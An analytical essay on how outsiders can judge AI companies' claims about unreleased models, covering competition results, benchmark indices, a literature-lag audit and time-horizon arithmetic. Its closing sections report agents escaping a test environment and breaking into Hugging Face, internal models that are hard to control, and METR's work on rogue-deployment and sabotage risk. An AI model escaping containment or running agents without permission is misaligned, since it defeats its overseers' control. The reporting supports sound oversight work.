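Companies can reduce doubts about conditions by publishing their methods before a test, which leaves them less freedom to change the rules later. OpenAI's result at the 2025 International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) shows the doubt that can arise otherwise. GPT-5 solved 11 of the 12 problems and an experimental model solved the last. Willison (2025) could not at first establish whether the models had been able to run the code they wrote. On 27 September, OpenAI researcher Ahmed El-Kishky confirmed that they had, without internet access. Running a program makes its mistakes considerably easier to find, so a reader who had assumed the tool-free conditions of the July Olympiad would have overestimated the result.

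Registering a test beforehand also prevents a company from quietly dropping out. OpenAI tried its model on the Olympiad after seeing how well it did on related tasks, according to Axios, and nobody would have known if it had failed. Suppose ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of reaching gold, and only those that succeed announce it. The chance of at least one announcement is 65 percent, and every announcement could be honest. The public would hear only about the successes and might conclude that gold was well within those models' ability.

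For its second round, which was limited to public models, First Proof set stricter rules in advance and paid expert graders to meet at Harvard for two days. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, reports that ChatGPT-5.5 Pro got four or five of the ten problems right and that the best academic scaffold got six or seven. The scores are ranges because some proofs were on the border of what a journal would accept with minor revisions, so even careful rules left some doubt about grading. In the February round, the companies' internal efforts had far outperformed their public models. Without common rules, no one can tell how much of that advantage came from better models and how much from human help.

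### Who believed the 2025 claims, and who waited

Tao wrote after the Olympiad that what an AI tool can do varies by several orders of magnitude depending on the resources and help it gets, and on how people report the results. He said he would "not be commenting on any self-reported AI competition performance results" whose methodology had not been public before the competition. *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* interprets this as a refusal to acknowledge OpenAI's achievement, though Tao added that his remarks were not about any single result. Google had not published its method beforehand either, but its result was not purely self-reported, because coordinators had marked the proofs.

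One LessWrong commenter replied that most of the changes Tao had imagined did not apply "unless OpenAI is lying". The reply is convincing on the problem statements, time limits and tools, which OpenAI's announcement covered. But the commenter also assumed that nobody had selected the answers by hand, which Wei's announcement did not say. Another commenter defended Tao by pointing out that without registration the public hears only about successes, and a successful company cannot correct for that by being honest.

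An estimate of what OpenAI's model could do should give the announcement some weight, because even a witness whose claims are false 30 percent of the time provides some information. Tao said only that he would not comment, not that he gave the announcement no weight. A policy like his makes sense for a famous mathematician whose comments are valuable publicity, because it gives companies a reason to disclose their methods before the next contest.

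The blogger Ben Werdmuller, responding to the announcement Willison had shared, also waited. He called the result undeniably impressive if true, but wanted somebody independent to verify and repeat it, and noted that OpenAI had not explained its arrangement with the three graders. Outsiders can't repeat a run on a model they don't have, so this standard means waiting for a release or a recreation. The wait did most readers little harm, because Huang and Yang's recreation appeared within days and Google's public model reached gold level in seven months. A competitor deciding where to invest, or a government preparing for more capable models, might not have been able to wait.

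Riehl wrote in Scientific American that she would never trust a language model to provide a proof she could not verify herself, and that she wanted formal proofs instead. Many of the 2026 announcements provided them, but readers still have to trust the company about everything except the theorem.

Davis and Marcus accepted the scores but withheld judgement on generality until outside scientists could examine the systems. Kevin Buzzard's doubt was about research. He recalled that as a new undergraduate with an Olympiad gold medal he had been "in no position to help any of the research mathematicians" at Cambridge, and he called the step from school techniques to modern research a big open question. Internal models settled that question within about a year by solving famous open problems. This doesn't make his doubt in July 2025 unreasonable, because those results came from later models and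 nobody could have predicted them with much confidence from the Olympiad scores alone.

Many people accepted the claims at once. Daniel Litt, a mathematician, called an AI tool that wins Olympiad gold "obviously immensely impressive", though he warned against concluding that mathematics was solved. A LessWrong commenter thought Tao was missing the larger point, and that people should treat competition mathematics as solved and ask what came next. Mowshowitz was more cautious: he was "mostly inclined to believe" OpenAI's account and thought outright cheating unlikely, but left open whether the methods would generalise. He also estimated an 80 percent chance that the run cost more than $1 million, though no outsider has been able to check the cost.

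The best answer to those who accepted the claims is that a company can mislead readers without lying. OpenAI's FrontierMath figure for o3 may well have been accurate, although no outsider tested the version that produced it, and Chen mentioned the aggressive computing settings. But a reader could easily have expected the released model to match that figure. Even so, the people who immediately believed the Olympiad scores were right about what a language model could do in 2025. The most suspicious commenter on LessWrong, who expected to find something misleading in any OpenAI announcement, also accepted that the model had achieved roughly the reported performance, and the main disagreement was over how general its abilities were.

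### The 2020 dispute over a cancer-screening model

Scientists had argued about claims from closed models before. In 2020, a Google team led by Scott Mayer McKinney published a study in *Nature* of an AI system that looks for breast cancer in X-ray images. The team reported that the system outperformed radiologists in some settings and worked on populations it had not trained on, but did not release the model or the code.

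Haibe-Kains and colleagues (2020) replied in the same journal, in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, that these omissions undermined the study's scientific value. McKinney's team had described its methods at length, but Haibe-Kains and colleagues found important gaps. The system combined three neural networks, and the paper did not give the learning rate (how much each training step changes a network) or the length of training for two of them. It also left out the settings for the random changes made to the training images, which can considerably affect performance. Without the code, other researchers would have to guess these details. Haibe-Kains and colleagues concluded that the study had become "a promotion of a closed technology".

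They suggested that Google could publish the code even if it depended on internal tools, and show how it worked on small artificial examples. If patient data had to stay private, Google could release the model's prediction for each case alongside the correct diagnosis, so others could redo the statistics. At the least, some trained independent investigators should be able to see the data and verify the analysis.

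McKinney and six colleagues at Google answered each of the main requests. Researchers could already apply for access to the larger of the two datasets, and another group had published results on it. The smaller one belonged to an American hospital system, so Google had no right to share it. McKinney's team supplied the missing training settings in an addendum. They wrote that most of the code built on software Google had already made public, and that much of the rest moved data around the company's own computers and was of "scant scientific value" to others. They declined to release the model because regulators might treat it as a medical device, people could misuse it, and its parameters might reveal private information about patients. They also argued that companies need to earn money from such technology to keep developing it.

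Google's case was strongest on the hospital data and the danger of an unregulated medical device. It was weaker on verification, because Google did not directly address the proposal to publish the model's predictions with the correct diagnoses. Publishing them would have let outsiders confirm the reported accuracy without running the model, though not test it on new patients. The addendum also shows that criticism can work, since it included details that Google had left out of a peer-reviewed paper.

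Readers of that paper had more to go on than the public had in July 2025. They had a long description of the methods and knew that reviewers had examined it, but dozens of scientists still thought this was not enough. Tao was therefore not holding AI companies to an unusual standard when he asked for methods in advance. A list of solved problems is convincing evidence of general ability only if readers trust how the company chose the problems, just as a list of correct diagnoses is convincing only if they trust how it chose the patients.

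### What became of earlier claims

Readers might hope to estimate the false-claim rate from past announcements. The table lists the best-known cases. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) gives the timing of the withdrawals in the last case.

| Claim | Status | What outsiders later learned |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 above 25% on FrontierMath (December 2024) | Unknown | Released version scored about 10%; no outside test of the original |
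| Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 1417 on LMArena (April 2025) | Revised | Score came from a customised version; the released one ranked much lower |
| OpenAI's Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Partly confirmed | Proofs correct; number of attempts unknown |
| Google's Olympiad gold (July 2025) | Partly confirmed | Proofs correct; later public version reached gold |
| OpenAI's 12 of 12 at the ICPC (September 2025) | Clarified | Models could run code |
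| OpenAI's six likely First Proof solutions (February 2026) | Revised | Five after six days |
| OpenAI's ten long-open problems (August 2026) | Partly confirmed | Lean proofs public; number of failures unknown |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof (September 2026) | Partly confirmed | Theorem correct; influence of others' drafts unknown |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts (October 2026) | Partly revised | Three withdrawn within a day; many still without complete Lean proofs |

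Nobody has shown any of these nine claims to be an outright invention, which is mildly reassuring. But even if all nine were genuine and randomly sampled, up to 28 percent of all such claims could be inventions without making this record surprising at the usual 5 percent level. The sample also isn't random, since seven of the claims come from one company and all nine became famous, some for spectacular results and others because something went wrong. Small exaggerations about less famous models may have gone unnoticed.

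The table also doesn't measure the false-claim rate that Bayes' rule needs, which is the chance that a company without a result would claim one anyway. Companies that had no result and stayed silent don't appear in any list of announcements, so estimating the rate would require a register of tests that companies declared before running them, including those that gave them nothing to announce.

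## What the gap does to measurements of AI progress

Even if every claim about an unreleased model were true, the apparent timing of AI progress would still depend on whether a chart shows models when they are announced or when they are released. On a chart of announced FrontierMath scores, the record jumps from about 2 percent to over 25 percent in December 2024, when OpenAI presented o3, and has barely risen by August 2025, when Deep Think scored 29 percent. On a chart of models that customers could use, o3 first appears in April 2025 at about 10 percent, and the next few months look like a period of rapid progress.

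Measurements of AI progress overstate what users can do if they count announced models as available, and understate what companies can do if they leave those models out. In late July 2025, a teacher who had read the headlines might have expected pupils to have software that could write five perfect Olympiad proofs, but the best product on sale averaged 13 points out of 42 in MathArena's test. A government official who looked only at that test would have thought the companies' best models scored 13 points, when two companies had models that scored 35.

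Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. A school rewriting its homework rules needs to know what pupils can use this term, while a security agency needs to know what the companies have now, because similar abilities may be on sale before it has finished preparing.

### How the main measures treat unreleased models

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which pools many benchmarks, predicts that a model with capability C will score

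1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where α is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the known scores, then scales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

To enter the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent. The methodology doesn't require a model to be released, so an internal model could qualify, but outsiders usually can't run one to score it. Epoch AI takes some scores from developers' own reports. It acknowledges that developers might report only flattering scores, and it limits this bias by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which publish results whether good or bad. It could do neither for a model that only the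 developer can run.

Epoch AI's trend line uses release dates and shows the best score rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. The data behind the line, which Epoch downloaded on 1 September 2026, have no entry for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from general release. The line therefore leaves out a model that was ahead in at least one field. Epoch included the model in a separate index of about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found it about seven months ahead of the trend there.

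Models that do get released also enter the index late, because it dates them by release. It lists o3 at 147.1 from April 2025, but OpenAI had already presented a version of o3 in December 2024. The best model on sale at the end of that month was o1, at 142.7. If the December o3 was already as capable as the one sold later, OpenAI was 4.4 points ahead of the public record, or nearly four months at the current pace.

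The preview may have been more capable than that. With Epoch's slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI, the preview's lead over the released o3 on that test (75.7 percent against 53) equals almost 5 points, or another four months. This estimate is probably too high because the preview had extra training on the puzzles, and a single benchmark is a poor guide to general capability.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a more explicit rule. METR publishes a time horizon estimate once the model is public and METR can stand behind the number. It warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR doesn't have the capacity to cover every release. After the update of 8 May 2026, the page still had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The same update added an early version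 of Claude Mythos Preview, so METR seems to count a model as public once a company has announced it, even if only selected users have access.

The International AI Safety Report, which a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes for governments, discussed an unreleased model separately from its main text. Its first full edition came out in January 2025, a few weeks after OpenAI presented o3. Bengio added a note about o3's test results, making clear that they were early and came from OpenAI. A reader could still have taken them as a forecast of the product, which scored lower on the one test where ARC Prize had measured both versions.

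Epoch has a different rule for its database of AI models, which is separate from the index. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires a trained model with a learning component and reliable documentation of its existence and relevance. The rule suits a list of what companies have built, but readers who want to know which models are on sale will need to check each entry.

Even a public model's score can reflect more than one system. Anthropic's safeguards sometimes stop Claude Fable 5 from answering, and testers can let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8 percent of the tasks in one composite index. Some testers counted the refusals as failures to measure Fable 5 alone, while others accepted the older model's answers because customers would receive them too. The stronger Claude Mythos 5 was not public, so independent testers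 could not evaluate it.

### The Frontier Lag audit

Academic studies are often further behind than the indices. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures how far behind they are. The figures below come from the September 2026 revision of this audit, which was first released in May.

Gringras and Salahshoor searched OpenAlex, a database of scholarly work, for papers about language models published between January 2022 and April 2026, and found 112,303 candidates. They used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping 18,574 papers that tested at least one named model on a task in medicine, law, coding, education or scientific reasoning and gave a numerical result. For 12,668 of these, they could compare the ECI of the paper's main model, normally the strongest one tested, with that of the best public model at the time of the test.

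The model in the median paper was 10.45 points behind. At 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. The best score was rising more slowly before September 2024, so the same gap would have meant a longer delay then. The gap grew by about 4 points a year.

The nine-month figure depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate most of those dates, because only 18.4 percent of the papers they could read in full gave one. For the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. If the estimated dates are too late, they exaggerate the gap, because better models came out in the meantime. But researchers who record the date may also be more careful to test a recent model, in which case three months is too low for the field as a whole. The audit provides convincing evidence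 that academic studies trail the best public models, but much weaker evidence of how many months they trail by.

Testing old models would matter less if readers could tell which model a conclusion applies to, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Of the full papers about models that can reason before answering, only 21.2 percent say whether the researchers had switched reasoning on. Researchers may also test a model without tools, a good scaffold or enough computing power. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine such factors each independently preserve 95 percent of a system's performance, only 63 percent remains. If each preserves 90 percent, 39 percent remains. These figures are only illustrative, because real factors aren't independent. For example, a model without one tool can sometimes make up for it with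 another.

The audit compares academic work with the best *public* model and leaves out papers that tested only unreleased ones. Using it to judge what companies can do therefore requires adding the lead of their internal models over the public ones. If the median study is three to nine months behind the public models, and those are three months behind the internal ones, the study describes abilities that the companies passed six months to a year before the researchers ran their test. Peer review and publication add more time.

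Gringras and Salahshoor propose that journals enforce a 13-item checklist for authors and that research funders pay for access to current models. Companies could fill in much of this checklist when they announce an internal result.

### What a lag of a few months does to a time horizon

A gap of a few months between internal and public models has a large effect on a measure that grows exponentially. If a quantity doubles every d months and public models trail internal ones by m months, the public figure is too low by a factor of 2^(m/d). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 3.6 months. The best public models had reached up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks. At that doubling time, a three-month lag would make the public figure too low by a factor of about 1.8,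 and a six-month lag by a factor of about 3.2.

Two rough checks suggest a slower doubling time of 4.3 months, which the table also shows. When Epoch launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about one doubling of METR's horizon, and at 14 points a year the index gains 5 points in 4.3 months. METR's own figures give a similar result over a longer period. The horizon rose from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is a doubling about every 4.2 months, although METR changed the tasks in between.

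| Lag behind internal models | Factor if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | Implied internal horizon (public: 27 hours) | Factor if it doubles every 4.3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | 33 hours | 1.2 |
| 3 months | 1.8 | 48 hours | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 86 hours | 2.6 |
| 9 months | 5.7 | 153 hours | 4.3 |

The calculation assumes that internal models follow the same trend as public ones, only earlier. Nobody outside the companies can check this. It could be wrong for a company whose strongest internal model specializes in mathematics, because METR's tasks mostly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It would also be wrong if the companies held back only the models unusually far ahead, which would make the true factor larger.

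The lag is also uncertain, because each model may have existed for some time before it was announced. The time from announcement to release was about one month for GPT-6 Astra, four for o3 and seven for a gold-level model from Google.

The factors in the table are more reliable than the hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated METR's earlier results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If the 3.6-month doubling time is equally robust, the factor for a six-month lag lies between about 2.9 and 3.6. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is comparable to the effect of a four-month lag.

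A horizon 3.2 times as long doesn't mean a model is 3.2 times as capable, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of the human time. Current horizons are far above that range, so successive doublings are probably closer to equal steps in difficulty than they were a few years ago.

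The release lag distorts the measured speed of progress only if it changes. If every model comes out exactly six months after its developer first has it, the public trend is six months late but has the right slope. If the lag grows from three months to six over a year, the public models of that year show only nine months of internal progress. A rise of 14 points on Epoch's public index would then correspond to a rise of almost 19 points inside the companies over the same year. If companies release models they had been holding back, progress will look faster than it was.

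### OpenAI's chart of open problems

In September 2026, OpenAI published a chart that compared an internal model unusually directly with GPT-6 Astra, which it had just released. The internal model solved up to about 48 percent of a selection of open mathematical problems, roughly three times Astra's best result, which puts Astra at about 16 percent. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026), OpenAI first gave Astra to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT's paying subscribers to follow within days. OpenAI had started training the model that solved Navier–Stokes in late August, before Astra's launch, so some customers got Astra when OpenAI was already working on a stronger model.

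OpenAI appears to have chosen the problems itself, which makes the percentages hard to interpret. Its much larger October release suggests a success rate closer to 9 percent. The comparison between the two models is more useful than either percentage because both attempted the same problems. It could still mislead if OpenAI picked the problems after seeing which ones the internal model could solve, or included many that Astra had already failed.

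Readers also can't tell from the chart how many months separate the two models. In Epoch's formula, a rise from 16 to 48 percent corresponds to about 7.5 points for a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, and almost 20 for one as gradual as WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with a slope of 0.08. At 14 points a year, these are leads of about six and seventeen months. Nobody has estimated the slope for OpenAI's selection, so "three times as many problems" could mean either lead.

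Ordinary benchmarks would hardly have shown a gap. At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported scores of 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 and 100 percent on the security benchmark ExploitBench, and Astra's FrontierMath score was nearly as high. A model twice as good could add almost nothing to these scores. Open problems have the advantage of leaving room for improvement, but outsiders can't repeat the comparison without the internal model.

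The model behind OpenAI's 722 manuscripts was still internal in October. If OpenAI later sells it, customers will need to know they are using the same model before they can test the claim in the chart.

### Stronger models inside the companies

The gap may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026), based on more than two dozen sources, reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Both had found these models hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

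OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back. Neither response contradicts the claim that stronger models exist.

The article is good evidence that many employees are worried, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is. Its sources were people familiar with internal debates, and the phrase "far more powerful" doesn't quantify the gap. Employees who want the company to slow down might also stress the most alarming tests. But OpenAI's chart and the autumn's research results also point to a large lead, at least in mathematics.

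If companies did stop releasing their best models, public measures would become a poor guide to those models' abilities. With time horizons still doubling every 3.6 months internally, a company that released nothing new for a year would have an internal model with a time horizon about ten times that of its public one. METR's public chart would level off, and a reader might conclude that AI had reached its limits.

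### Safety when the developer is the first user

Governments and outside testers often assess a model shortly before release. That timing is reasonable for checking whether customers could misuse the model, but the developer's own staff may already have been using it for months, with access to the company's code and computers. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 escaped from a test environment, so an assessment just before release can come too late.

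METR has tried assessing companies on a schedule instead. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and told it how their staff used and monitored the models. METR examined whether AI agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any person's knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. It expected this to change within months and tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

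This avoids the problem of the missing models, because METR tested what each company had at the time, whether or not the company planned to sell it. But the companies kept considerable control over what the public would learn. They could redact non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR saying so. METR acknowledges that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were not solidly defensible and not particularly relevant, partly to preserve its relationships with the companies. It also acknowledges that it tried not to invite comparisons between them. The companies could not veto the report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

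Anthropic has also published its own assessments of internal use. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 covered sabotage risk from both internal and external use and called it very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts.

A later Anthropic report, from February 2026, shows how much such an assessment can depend on evidence that readers can't see. METR (2026), a review of the report, noted that its section on the risks of AI automating AI research relied substantially on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of faster progress and a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the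 survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked ways in which AI could substantially speed up research. Without a reviewer with some inside knowledge, readers would have had only Anthropic's summary of the survey.

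The law requires some disclosure too. A reference guide from METR covers four sets of rules for developers of the most capable models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois' SB 315 and the European Union's Code of Practice. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessments of those risks. State officials can therefore learn about a dangerous internal model before its release, but the summaries are exempt from public-records requests, so independent researchers can't use them to correct their charts.

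System cards usually come out with the model they describe, after the period of purely internal use has ended. Companies could still make them more useful for measuring progress by stating when staff began using the model and how it scored at that point. With both facts for each release, outsiders could calculate the lag instead of assuming it, and see whether it was growing. A company worried about revealing its current lead would give away little, because the figures would describe a model its competitors could already buy.
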